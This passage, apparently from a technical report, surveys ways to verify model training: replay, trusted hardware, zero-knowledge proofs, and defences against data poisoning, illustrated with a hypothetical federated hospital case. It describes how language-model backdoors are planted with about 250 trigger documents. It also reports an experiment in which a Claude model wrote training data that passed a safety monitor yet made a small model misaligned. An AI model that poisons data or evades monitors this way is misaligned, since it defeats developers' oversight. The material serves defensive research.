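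*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a way for an auditor to repeat an entire training run on a different chip and get exactly the same result. Both the trainer and the auditor calculate with more digits than they need and round after each intermediate operation, so two chips that get 0.12341 and 0.12342 both arrive at 0.1234. Rounding alone fails near a boundary, because 0.123449 becomes 0.1234 and 0.123451 becomes 0.1235. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded the close cases, and the auditor rounds them the same way. The auditor can then check the training by comparing hashes. In a test on an image classifier, training took 11 seconds, the audit took 13.5 seconds, and storage came to 18 megabytes.

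Exact matches also let several machines check each other. *Proof of Training* (Krzywiecki and Wechta, 2025) proposes a blockchain whose nodes each repeat a stage of training and record whether they agree. A node could skip the work by copying the published result, so each node also has to hash the model's errors on the individual examples, which training software normally averages and discards. Every node needs the same seed, software version and data, so the method won't work for hospitals that can't share their X-rays.

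### Forged logs and proof of training data

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log would take at least as much work as honest training. Later researchers disproved this for early versions of the scheme by constructing logs that passed the check with less work.

Jia and colleagues worried about someone who has stolen a model and wants to avoid paying for training. Hospital D can afford the training, but it may want to hide what data it used. Choi and colleagues address this kind of cheating with a stricter goal, proof of training data, which requires the check to hold even against a developer willing to spend more on a false history than it spent on training.

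Their main defence is to stop the developer from choosing the starting weights or the order of the data. The developer hashes every example, joins the hashes together, adds a random number r, and hashes the result:

seed = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r)

A public formula then turns the seed into the starting weights and the order of the examples. Suppose D trains on its own X-rays plus 60,000 images from the private clinic, and later leaves the clinic's images off the list it declares. The shorter list gives a different seed and a completely different order that won't match the checkpoints. In the hospitals' federated run, each round starts from the shared model, so the seed would determine only the order.

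A model does slightly better for a while on examples it has just seen, and the auditor can use this to test whether the checkpoints fit the declared order. For each example, she takes the model's average error on data held back from training and subtracts its error on that example. The difference jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the example, then fades. Choi and colleagues saw this in a 124-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2 that they trained on 8.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and in published checkpoints of models with up to 1 billion parameters. Testing 1% of the examples takes about 1.3% as much computation as the training run. The test exposes checkpoints the developer made up and data it claimed to use but skipped.

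The test can't find extra data, because the auditor has no copy of the clinic's images to run it on. But extra data can move the weights unusually far in the stretch of training where the developer added it, and the auditor can then repeat that stretch. In the GPT-2 experiments, this worked when the developer had added just 5% of text from another source to one stretch. Choi and colleagues warn that a modest addition to a few stretches would still go undetected, and that the method can't yet detect planted backdoors or copyright violations. It may also need changes for image models, which often train on the same data many times.

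### The odds of catching a fake stretch

A forger has a harder time if the verifier picks stretches at random after the forger has committed to the whole run. In *SciCheck*, the scientist who trains the model publishes a Merkle root of the checkpoints after each pass through the data. If a share s of the stretches is fake, the chance that k random picks all miss them is at most

(1 − s)ᵏ

With ten picks, a run that is 10% fake passes up to 35% of the time, and a run that is 30% fake passes about 3% of the time. The measured pass rates were 31 to 49% and 2 to 4%, respectively. To have a 95% chance of catching a run that is 10% fake, the verifier needs 29 picks.

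Like the regulator's sample of X-rays, this method is unlikely to catch small changes. If someone tampered with a single stretch, for example to plant a backdoor, the verifier would have had only a 1.5 to 12% chance of picking that stretch in these experiments. The verifier should also check that each stretch begins where the previous one ended and that the last one ends at the submitted model. Otherwise, a scientist could log one run and submit the model from another. The committed hashes are enough for this check, but the *SciCheck* protocol doesn't include it yet.

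Repeating ten stretches of training took less than 1.5 seconds. But the verifier first had to train a reference model to set the tolerance, so the full check required 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as retraining. The largest model tested had about 500,000 parameters, and the experiments did not use a ledger.

### Repeating steps during training

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, tested re-execution on much larger models, with up to 2.02 billion parameters. Their checking software runs beside the training program and does four things at each step:

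1. It hashes the batch of data.
2. It takes a short fingerprint of the weights before and after the step, by multiplying each block of weights by a small fixed matrix and hashing the result.
3. It signs the record and links it to the previous one.
4. With a probability of 1%, it repeats the step and checks that the result matches.

The fingerprint after one step must equal the fingerprint before the next, which stops the trainer from swapping in different weights between steps. Liu and Sharma prove that changing only a few weights will almost certainly alter the fingerprint.

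The software adds little overhead because it doesn't keep full checkpoints. Training the 2.02-billion-parameter model on two graphics processors took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. Liu and Sharma measured this over 100 million tokens, a tiny fraction of what full training would use.

In tests, the method was almost certain to detect undeclared data in amounts that earlier research had found enough to poison a model. It also detected added data, which the memorisation test misses. But the tests spread the changes evenly over the run, and changes confined to a few steps are harder to detect. If the software repeats 1% of the steps, it has about a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300 altered steps, but only a 1% chance of catching a single altered step.

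The checking software runs on the trainer's machine. Liu and Sharma scramble its code to hide its keys, and assume that the trainer can't copy, change or imitate it. This assumption seems the weakest part of the design, because the trainer could study the program for as long as it liked. Their security proof also assumes a stronger cryptographic component than the one they used in practice, where they replaced it to gain speed.

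### Atlas and trusted hardware

Hardware attestation relies on a trusted processor that can protect software from the machine's owner. The processor loads the software into an isolated area and hashes it. The software then creates a signing key that never leaves that area. The processor signs a report containing the software's hash and the matching public key, and the manufacturer's certificate vouches for the processor's signature. If the hash matches the agreed training software, an auditor can conclude that any record signed with that key came from that software.

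Spoczynski and colleagues, at Intel Labs, built Atlas on this idea, using an Intel technology called TDX that isolates a whole virtual machine. If hospital D used Atlas for its local training, the process would look like this:

1. Atlas hashes the images, the training code and the starting model, and checks the signed records for each of them.
2. The training software runs inside the isolated area while Atlas records its settings and the changes to the model.
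3. Atlas hashes the resulting update and signs a record of the whole operation with a key from inside the isolated area.
4. The record includes the hash of each input's own record, so the records form a chain back to the original data.
5. Atlas sends the record to an extended version of Rekor, the transparency log, which accepts it only if the signature and hardware measurements are valid.

The auditor checks the signatures and hashes, then the hardware reports, and then the chain of earlier records as far back as she wants. In an ordinary signed manifest, D's staff state which dataset they used. Atlas instead hashes the files that go into the training software, so if the script read version 2 of the dataset from an old folder, the record would show version 2.

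Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas by fine-tuning BERT, a widely used language model, and versions of the BGE reranker built on language models with about 2 billion parameters. The reranker sorts search results by relevance. Training took less than 8% longer with Atlas, mainly because of the time spent creating manifests. The researchers call their performance tests preliminary, and they cite separate work in which trusted hardware slowed language models such as Llama 2 by less than 10%.

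Atlas depends on the hardware and cryptography having no known flaws, every organisation protecting its keys, and the operators of the transparency service and the verifiers being honest. Spoczynski and colleagues explicitly exclude physical attacks and side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signs such as timing or power use. In 2025 researchers showed that an attacker with physical access to a server can defeat current trusted hardware. Hospital D has that access if the server is in its own building. Its attestation would be more convincing if the server were in a data centre whose operator had no stake in the model.

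Graphics processors, which do most of the computation in training, are another gap. Atlas isolates the main processor and protects data passing between it and the graphics processor, but Spoczynski and colleagues say that support for attesting graphics processors is still a problem. Nvidia now offers a confidential mode on data-centre chips such as the H100, in which the chip encrypts its traffic and signs a report on its identity and firmware. That report doesn't cover the training program, so an auditor has to check it together with the main processor's report for every chip in the run. Atlas also doesn't yet support training across several machines or federated learning, both of which the hospitals need.

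### What a zero-knowledge proof shows

A zero-knowledge proof of training lets the regulator check a training step without trusting a chip or seeing any X-rays. Hospital D publishes commitments to its images, the old model and the new one. The proof shows anyone that D has images and models matching these commitments, and that the agreed training step, run on those images, turns the old model into the new one. It reveals nothing else about the images or models.

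To make the proof, D's software writes the training step as a long list of equations in whole numbers, modulo a large prime. It runs the step and keeps every intermediate value, commits to those values, and proves that they satisfy all the equations. Most of the equations are sums, because each number in a matrix product is a sum of products. A method called the sumcheck protocol lets the regulator check a sum without adding it up herself. Suppose D claims that

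g(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy

adds up to 11 over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. D adds up the cases for y but leaves x open, and sends the formula 5x + 3. The regulator puts in 0 and 1, gets 3 and 8, and confirms that they add up to 11.
2. She picks a random value for x, say 4, for which the formula gives 23.
3. D sets x to 4, leaves y open, and sends 8 + 7y. She puts in 0 and 1, gets 8 and 15, and confirms that they add up to 23.
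4. She picks a random value for y, say 5, for which the formula gives 43. She then works out g(4, 5) herself and also gets 43.

If the true total weren't 11, D would have to send a wrong formula in step 1 to pass the first check. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the wrong formula would almost certainly give the wrong value for a random x. D would then have to keep lying until the regulator's own calculation exposed it. A sum with a million terms takes only about 20 rounds. In a real proof, D's commitment supplies the numbers for the last calculation, and random masks hide the formulas so they reveal nothing about the images.

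### Proving times from Kaizen to 2026

The proof can be checked quickly but takes a long time to make. A 2023 system for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model than a neural network, took 72 seconds to make one pass through 262,144 records and produce the proof. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, the proof was 350 megabytes.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, which can prove a training run of any length. Each new proof covers the latest training step and confirms that the previous proof was valid, so the last proof covers the entire run. That proof is 1.36 megabytes long and takes about a tenth of a second to check. Proving each step took 22 minutes for an image classifier with 10 million parameters and batches of 16. At that rate, proving one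 pass through D's 1,048,576 X-rays (65,536 steps) would take about 2.7 years, and the hospitals' model is two and a half times as large.

Other systems are faster. *zkDL* (2023) reports proof times of less than a second per training step for an eight-layer network, also with 10 million parameters, in batches of 64. At that speed, one pass through D's images would take under five hours, although the networks differ and *zkDL* generated its proofs on graphics processors.

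By 2026 researchers had produced proofs of training steps for models with billions of parameters, but only for low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that reduces computation by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that a system called VeriLoRA needed 122 to 249 seconds to prove one step on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving a short job of 1,000 steps would take about one and a half to three days. Xia and colleagues also report 17 to 31 seconds per step for the system in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which used two to four graphics processors, but they found no model size for it.

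Proofs take a lot of computing resources, partly because training chips are built for 8- or 16-bit numbers, whereas many proof systems calculate with numbers of about 256 bits. The prover also has to process every intermediate value. To prove one step for a model with 7 billion parameters, VeriLoRA worked through about 2.9 terabytes of data, and it fitted on one graphics processor only because it processed the model layer by layer.

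One way to reduce the computation needed for a proof is to prove less. The method in *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which the paper calls a proof of training, proves that a committed model reaches a claimed score on test inputs that the auditor chose. The amount of computation doesn't depend on the length of the training run. Xia and colleagues report times of 41 to 131 seconds for models with 1.1 to 13 billion parameters. Such a proof could help a regulator confirm a model's accuracy, but it wouldn't show which X-rays the model was trained on.

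An auditor who relies on a proof has to trust the cryptography behind it. Many of these proof systems use elliptic curves of about the same size as the ones now in doubt, though others use only hash functions. She also has to trust that the equations describe the agreed training procedure, because a proof about the wrong equations will still pass verification.

### Where the committed inputs came from

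All three methods would catch the mismatch at hospital D, where the training script read version 2 of the dataset instead of version 3. Repeating the steps with version 3 would give a different update, and D couldn't make a valid proof that its update came from version 3. Atlas, which uses trusted hardware, would record the hash of version 2, but somebody would have to compare that hash with the manifest to find the mismatch.

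The other failures at D would go undetected. If a program copied the labels from old reports, those labels would still be in the committed data and the computation on them would still be correct. The 900 X-rays filed under the wrong patients would produce the same update in a replay as in the original run. D could also train 20 updates and submit the best one with a valid proof. Choi and colleagues' seed formula deliberately allows this by including a random number that the developer chooses, so that developers can run several experiments.

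These methods have a good chance of exposing D if it trains on the clinic's 60,000 images but leaves them out of its manifest. If D lists the images as its own, however, every check succeeds even though D had no right to use them. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* makes the same distinction, using provenance records to show which datasets were eligible and proofs to show which batches the developer used.

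A proof can help answer questions about the committed data. In ZkAudit, a system described by Allen and colleagues, a developer first proves that a committed dataset produced a committed model. An auditor can later request a calculation on the dataset and model and get a proof that the answer is correct. For example, the regulator could ask how many of hospital C's images came from the portable machine without seeing any patient's X-ray. The accuracy of the count would depend on whether C's files name the right machines.

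These methods would greatly reduce the oracle problem for the hospitals. If an auditor can check the 48 updates by computation, only the four dataset manifests and the claim that nothing is missing still depend entirely on a hospital's word. Four manifests are few enough for an inspector to visit each hospital and compare its manifest with the archive.

Replay is probably the best choice for the hospitals today, because the regulator can repeat a few stretches on site with little computation, and training needs no special hardware. Proofs would suit the hospitals better if regulators weren't allowed to see the images, but they would need much faster provers. The methods in the table differ in the computing resources they need and in whom the auditor must trust, but none checks where the committed data came from.

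| Method | What the auditor must trust | Added cost | Largest model shown | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay from a log | The machine she repeats the steps on, and her tolerance | 1.3% of the training computation for the memorisation tests, plus any repeated stretches | 124 million parameters, trained for the test | Choi and colleagues |
| Replay during training | The scrambled checking program on the trainer's machine | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | 2.02 billion parameters, short run | Liu and Sharma |
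| Trusted hardware | The chip maker, whoever can reach the server, and the log's operator | Less than 8% more time | About 2 billion parameters, fine-tuning | Spoczynski and colleagues |
| Zero-knowledge proof of each step | The cryptography and the equations | About 1,000 times the cost of the step | 13 billion parameters, fine-tuning steps | Xia and colleagues |

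## Which attacks on a model the trail can detect

Even if the hospitals' record is complete and true, and replay or a proof ties it to the computation, it may not show whether the model is sound. Whether it reveals tampering depends mostly on timing. If someone alters data after its owner has committed to it, the hashes no longer match. If someone alters the data earlier, the owner commits to the altered version and every later check succeeds.

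Data poisoning is the deliberate addition or alteration of training examples. The attacker may want the model to perform badly, make one particular mistake, or contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input includes a certain trigger. *Poisoned Acoustics* matches each unsigned stage of training to an attack that could enter there. Signing a stage protects the data from then on, but not from people who influenced it before the first signature, who could be almost anyone if the data came from the public web.

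### Images that change after someone lists them

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses where the images can be found. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million addresses with captions, and users have to download the pictures from the original websites. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) points out that when an owner stops paying for a domain name, somebody else can buy it and put a different picture at the old address. The paper calls this split-view poisoning, because the person who compiled the list saw one picture and the person who downloads the picture later gets another.

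At 2023 prices, control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, would have cost at most 60 dollars a year. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of the dataset and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. Attacks meant to make a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsafe worked more than 90% of the time. They also bought a few lapsed domains, served no images from them, and counted the requests. In six months they saw over 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned.

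Recorded hashes stop an attacker from poisoning a dataset by replacing its images after collection. The compiler stores the SHA-256 hash of each image on the day of collection, and the downloader discards any image that doesn't match. The hashes must be made at collection because images can be replaced before the dataset is released. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on lapsed domains that an attacker could have bought for under 1,000 dollars. Hashes made that day would have covered whatever was at those addresses by then. The hashes must also cover the images themselves. LAION-5B's hashes covered only the text of each address and caption, so a picture could change without affecting them.

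The check also raises many false alarms, because websites resize, recompress and replace pictures for ordinary reasons. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million captioned images. In 2023, 2.9 million of the addresses still led to an image, but only 1.1 million of the images had the original hash. A strict check would therefore discard the other 1.8 million, or 62%. They found only one domain in the dataset that had both changed hands and begun to serve visibly different pictures, and its new owner was showing advertisements. A mismatch is therefore very weak evidence of an attack, and a developer who uses strict hashes discards mostly good data.

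Some hash functions tolerate small changes and would keep more of the images, but an attacker can design a picture that passes the check. Distributing the images themselves would avoid the problem, though Carlini and colleagues consider this unrealistic because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. A developer can hash the files it downloaded, which shows what went into the model but not whether the dataset's compiler saw the same pictures.

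Only two of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied came with image hashes, and most of the popular download scripts ignored them. After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six datasets added SHA-256 hashes, and the most widely used download tool gained an option to check them. But three large datasets released after the paper's first version have no hashes. The hashes also rely on the maintainer giving everyone the same list, so the paper recommends a public log of dataset entries, similar to the logs for website certificates.

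Security agencies have also taken up the warning. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with partners in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends hashes, signatures and an append-only signed ledger of changes to data. CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework* notes that the guidance covers split-view poisoning and repeats the 60-dollar figure.

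### Edits that are present when the snapshot is taken

Wikipedia doesn't allow developers to crawl its live pages and instead publishes snapshots of the whole encyclopedia on fixed dates. Everyone who downloads a snapshot gets the same file, so its hash will match even if the file contains vandalism. Volunteers usually undo malicious edits quickly, but any that are still on a page when it is copied stay in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning" for deliberately timing edits to exploit this.

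Carlini and colleagues conservatively estimate that the copying is predictable enough for an attacker to get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. The median across other language editions was 8.2%. They calculated these figures from past editing records and made no edits themselves. They expect that blocks on accounts and limits on editing speed would hold a real attacker to much lower percentages. Even a small fraction of 6.5% would be far more than the image attack needed.

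Comparing hashes cannot expose these edits, because no clean version of the snapshot exists to compare with. Wikipedia could correct the data before anyone commits to it by holding each snapshot for a day and applying the corrections that trusted moderators make in that time. In the editing records, moderators had undone 50% of the malicious edits after five minutes and 90% after a day, so a day's delay would remove most of them. Edits that look valid to a human reader would probably survive.

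The trail is still useful after training. Wikipedia records the time of every edit, so if a developer's manifest identifies the snapshot used, an auditor can find passages that moderators later removed and list the models trained on them.

An intruder could also switch the labels on 500 X-rays in hospital D's archive a week before D signs its manifest. As with the misfiled X-rays, sampling and replay would find nothing wrong, and only an older backup or the patients' notes would reveal the switch. If D signed each label when the radiologist entered it, the intruder would have much less time to make the switch.

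### Authentic data that does harm

An audit trail can miss poisoning when nobody alters the data. INSS (2026), an Israeli security institute, lists the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites, as a real case of data poisoning. An article on such a site is exactly what its publisher wrote. A developer can accurately record its address, date and hash, but the record won't show whether the article is propaganda. Similarly, according to the NSA guidance, signed labels on media give context about a file's origin but don't establish that its content is true.

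A few hundred documents may be enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each training set. The documents trained the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to plant the backdoor and 100 were not, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

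If an attacker needs a roughly constant number of poisoned documents, large models are easier targets, because a bigger dataset offers more places to insert the same 250 documents. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where raising the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

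An auditor who checks data by sampling is therefore unlikely to find the planted documents. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If documents averaged 1,000 tokens, the training set held about 260 million of them. A random sample of 300 would have about a 0.03% chance of including a planted document. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read about three million documents, and she would still have to recognise the planted one.

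The experiment shows that planting a backdoor takes little data, but not that released models contain one. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complex ones may need more examples. When Souly and colleagues continued training with clean data, a different backdoor slowly weakened. They didn't test whether backdoors survive the safety training that developers normally apply before release, and earlier studies of this were inconclusive.

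A developer can screen the data before training, and the audit trail can record which screening tool it used and what the tool found. That record can be accurate even when the data is harmful. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told a Claude model to write training data that would pass a safety monitor and still make a small research model misaligned, so that it behaved in ways its developers don't want. Claude could practise against the monitor, and with enough attempts it succeeded. The test was deliberately one-sided and covered only one of several defences that Anthropic uses. The harm may also not be visible in the examples, since according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers have produced broad misbehaviour by training on harmless or unrelated data.

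Stokes and colleagues chose hashes for VAMP partly because statistical tools for detecting poisoned data miss some bad examples and reject some good ones. Hash checks almost never make mistakes about whether a file has changed, but they can't replace the statistical tools because they don't test whether the original file was harmful. The NSA guidance recommends using both, with the dataset inspected first and signed when it enters storage. It also calls for model developers to certify that their training data contained no known compromised data. A developer who doesn't know that a dataset contains 250 planted documents can honestly sign that statement.

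### Detecting a bad update and attributing it

In federated training, attribution (finding out who submitted an update) is a separate task from detection (finding out that the update is bad), though people often treat them as one. The hospitals' ledger works well for attribution, since C's signature on record 38 connects the faulty update from round 7 to C's key. But the signature and hash verify even though the update has a bug, so somebody has to find the bug by other means.

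The usual defense is robust aggregation, which combines updates in a way that limits the influence of extreme values. In the earlier example, the hospitals' updates changed one parameter by +4, +2, −6 and +4, with an average of 1. If the bug had been worse and C had submitted −600, the average would have been −147.5, and the shared model would probably have been useless. The median would have been 3. The median protects against one bad hospital out of four, but if D had also submitted −600, it would have fallen to −299.

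A robust rule can be unfair to an honest outlier. Hospital C X-rays the sickest patients, so its −6 may reflect something the model should learn from them, but the median of the original four values (3 again) gives it less weight than the average did. If this happens in every round, the final model may work worse for those patients.

If the hospitals have kept the files behind each hash, they can use the trail to look at C's earlier updates. A steady difference since round 1 suggests different patients, while a sudden change in round 7 suggests a fault or an intruder. Robust aggregation limits the damage before the update enters the shared model, which the trail can't do. But an attacker can get past the robust rule by keeping each update just within the limits, and then the trail is useful again. A small push in the same direction in all 12 rounds may be obvious in the history even if it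 can't be seen in any single round.

Al Mallah and López's monitoring nodes use such histories to give the training nodes a list of reliable workers. The design works with any detection method that judges behaviour over time. Its main weakness is that the early rounds are unprotected, because the monitors need some history before they can judge anyone. Al Mallah and López tested it with random updates, which are about the easiest attack to notice and which began only after epoch 30. They criticise earlier ledger designs for checking little more than signatures, or for protecting the integrity of updates without checking their quality.

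Balla and Lalis describe AuditFL as an incomplete defence against poisoning and say that robust aggregation has to provide the rest of the defence. They also discuss BlockFLA, a system that records the hashes of updates, takes deposits from participants, and penalises those it detects planting backdoors. An honest hospital would lose its deposit if the system wrongly flagged it.

The signature on an update also identifies only the key that signed it. The cause of C's faulty update could be a programming error, a dishonest employee, or mislabelled images from a contractor who also works for the other hospitals. To investigate further, the regulator would have to follow the pointers from C's update to its dataset manifest, and from there to the labelling script and the archive export. Secure aggregation could prevent her from taking the first step, because it hides C's update.

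### Finding and removing a poisoned source

Recorded origins can also help with detection. In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017), which *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues proposed to judge data by its source instead of one example at a time. The method works like this:

1. The developer groups the training examples by something in their recorded origin, such as the device that produced them.
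2. For each group, the developer trains one model with the group and one without it.
3. The developer tests both models on data it trusts.
4. If the model does better without the group, the developer removes the whole group.

They also described a version for cases in which no trusted data is available, and reported that using origins improved on earlier detection methods.

Suppose five contractors labelled hospital D's X-rays. D trains one model on all the X-rays and five more that each leave out one contractor's. The first model gets 88% of the trusted test cases right. Four of the others get about 87%, because they have less data. The fifth gets 90%, so the labels from the contractor it left out were probably making the model worse. A single bad label is hard to spot, but a few thousand from the same source can measurably affect accuracy. D should repeat the training several times, because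 two runs on identical data can differ by a percentage point through chance.

The method has two serious weaknesses. First, it finds only harm that the trusted test measures. In the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues, the models behaved normally whenever the trigger was absent, so a model would score about the same on an ordinary test whether or not its training data included the poisoned source. Second, an attacker who spreads 250 documents over 250 websites leaves no group large enough to stand out. The method therefore works much better against careless or broadly harmful sources than against a skilled attacker with one narrow aim.

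It also needs the right records. The leaves of D's Merkle tree don't cover who labelled an image or which scanner took it, so someone investigating two years later couldn't group the images by contractor from the manifest alone. D would have to add the labeller, scanner and date to each leaf before training, which would take a few dozen bytes per image, or well under 100 megabytes for the entire dataset.

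The trail is most reliable for tracing a problem that someone has already discovered. If a court finds that a contractor invented diagnoses, the hospitals can search their manifests for that contractor's labels and follow the links forward to every model that used them, without any statistical test. The signed ledger in the NSA guidance is likewise meant to help identify the sources of maliciously modified data.

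Deleting the bad images from the archive doesn't repair the model, because its parameters still reflect them. More training on clean data might weaken the effect, but Souly and colleagues found that how quickly it weakened varied with how the attacker had mixed in the poisoned examples, and they couldn't explain the pattern. The safe course, as after a key theft, is to retrain from the last model trained without the bad data. If the contractor's labels were in D's dataset from the start, the hospitals have to repeat all 12 rounds from the starting model.

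### What each attacker can do

Whether the trail can detect an attack depends as much on the attacker's access as on the method. If a cloud provider that stores the hospitals' files swaps one of them, the next hash check would expose the swap. If the provider also runs the training, it could interfere with the computation, and the hospitals would need to replay the training or use trusted hardware to detect it.

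The table assumes that the hospitals sign their manifests before training, run SmartBFT, publish their block hashes outside the group, use robust aggregation, and keep the files needed for a replay.

| Attacker | Prevented | Detected | Attributed | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Training on files altered after signing, if the software checks hashes first | Any alteration after signing | Rarely, because a mismatch doesn't identify the culprit | Harmful data planted before signing |
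| Participant | Updates that start from the wrong shared model | Rewritten records and crude bad updates | To the hospital whose key signed the update | Harmful data in an accurate manifest, and subtle bad updates |
| Aggregator | Wrong averages, if the hospitals replay each round before endorsing it | Wrong averages and dropped updates, on replay | To the aggregator, through its signature on the shared model | False claims that a file was unavailable, unless the hospitals signed receipts |
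| Cloud provider | Use of swapped files, if the software checks hashes first | Swapped or deleted files | Partly, because others may also have had access | Interference with the training itself, without replay or trusted hardware |
| Colluding ledger nodes | Conflicting blocks, if only one of the four nodes is dishonest | Conflicting blocks, when readers compare published hashes | To the nodes that signed both versions | Changes that all four agree on before publishing a hash |
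| Key thief | New records in finished rounds | Forged records, if the key's owner reviews the ledger | Wrongly, to the key's owner | Forged records that nobody reviews |

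## Privacy, erasure and legal record-keeping

Most of these defences work only if the hospitals keep old records and files for years, but patients can often demand that a hospital delete their data. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives them this right, along with a right to have errors corrected, and requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need. The right to erasure has exceptions, such as for records that another law requires a hospital to keep, but these may not cover everything the hospitals record.

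Suppose a technician at hospital B types a patient's name and diagnosis into a comment field, and B writes the comment to the ledger. All four hospitals now hold a copy. They could agree to rewrite that block and every later one, but the block hashes they had published outside the group would no longer match the ledger. The regulator would have only the hospitals' word that this was a lawful deletion and not a cover-up.

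The hospitals can avoid this case if their chaincode rejects free text. Hashes of patient data are a harder case. The most detailed advice on them is in *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators. The EDPB published a draft in April 2025 and adopted the final version on 7 July 2026. Very little changed in between, according to *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May. The final version keeps the warning that an organisation can't excuse a breach of the GDPR on the grounds that deletion is technically impossible.

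### When a hash is personal data

Although nobody can reverse a hash function, anyone can hash a guess and compare the result. Suppose a patient's leaf covered only her ten-digit patient number and her diagnosis. A modern graphics card can try all ten billion possible numbers in seconds. Someone who already knew her number would need at most 14 tries to find her diagnosis if the hospital used 14 diagnoses. The EDPB therefore treats a hash of personal data as personal data.

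Hospital D's leaves are safer than this because they also cover the hash of the image file, and nobody can guess a whole X-ray. But a clinic with a copy of Maria's X-ray could rebuild her leaf and, if it could see the original leaf, learn that D had used the image for training. The ledger holds only the root, which can't be used to test a guess about one patient without the other hashes on her path.

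The regulator's audit reveals some of those hashes. When D proves that an X-ray belongs to its dataset, it sends 20 hashes, one of which is the leaf of the neighbouring image. The regulator's 300 samples would therefore reveal the leaves of up to 300 other patients.

### Salts, commitments and destroyed keys

D can block such guesses by adding a long random number, called a salt, to each leaf:

leafᵢ = SHA-256(saltᵢ ‖ identifierᵢ ‖ labelᵢ ‖ hash of imageᵢ)

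A secret 32-byte salt prevents even someone who has Maria's X-ray, number and diagnosis from reproducing her leaf. The salts for all 1,048,576 images take up about 34 megabytes, and D stores them with the images, off the ledger. If Maria asks for erasure, D deletes her image, label and salt but keeps her leaf, because the other patients' paths to the root depend on it.

Each image needs its own salt. If D used one salt for the whole archive, deleting it would make every image uncheckable. If D calculated the salts from one master key, it could recreate Maria's salt at any time, so deleting that salt would achieve nothing. Every copy of Maria's salt has to be deleted, including those in D's backups and any that the regulator received in an earlier sample.

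Another option is a commitment that hides its contents perfectly, such as the Pedersen commitments described earlier. In a toy version, D commits to a value m by choosing a random number o and computing the remainder when m + 3o is divided by 11. For m = 4 and o = 5 the result is 8, but m = 1 and o = 6 also give 8, and every other value of m has some o that gives 8. Once D deletes m and o, no amount of computing can recover the value from the commitment.

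The same property is a risk for the audit, because anyone who knows the secret multiplier, here 3, can pretend that the commitment was to 1 all along. Real commitments usually rely on the kind of elliptic curve now in doubt to keep the multiplier secret. If those curves are broken, the commitments would still protect Maria's privacy, but the regulator could no longer rely on them as evidence, so salted SHA-256 hashes look like the better choice for the hospitals.

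D could also put encrypted data on the ledger and destroy the key when someone asks for erasure. The EDPB accepts that this makes the data unreadable for a time, but still counts the encrypted data as personal data and warns that any encryption will eventually become outdated. Nobody can renew old encryption as an archive renews old signatures, because a former member may have kept a copy of the data under the old encryption.

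| On the ledger | Deleted on request | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted record | The key | Data that a leaked key or a future attack could open |
| Plain hash | The record | A hash that anyone can test guesses against |
| Salted hash | The record and its salt | A hash that nobody can link to the patient, if no copy of the salt survives |
| Perfectly hiding commitment | The record and its random number | A value that fits every possible record |

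Whether the remaining hash is legally anonymous is not fully settled. According to Gornitzky's *EDPB Publishes New Guidance on Blockchain, Anonymisation and Web Scraping for AI* (2026), the board's separate guidelines on anonymisation were still a draft open for comment in August 2026. Deleting a salt also does not remove traces of Maria's X-ray from the model itself, the kind of leak that worried MELLODDY's partners.

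### What erasure costs the auditor

If 500 patients asked D to delete one image each in the two years before the regulator's visit, her 300 random picks would have about a 13% chance of hitting at least one blank, which is a minor nuisance. But if D had altered 50 images, it could delete them and claim that patients had asked. D should therefore enter a signed note of each erasure, with the leaf's position and the date but not the patient's name. The dates would show suspicious clusters, such as 50 erasures in the week after an accident.

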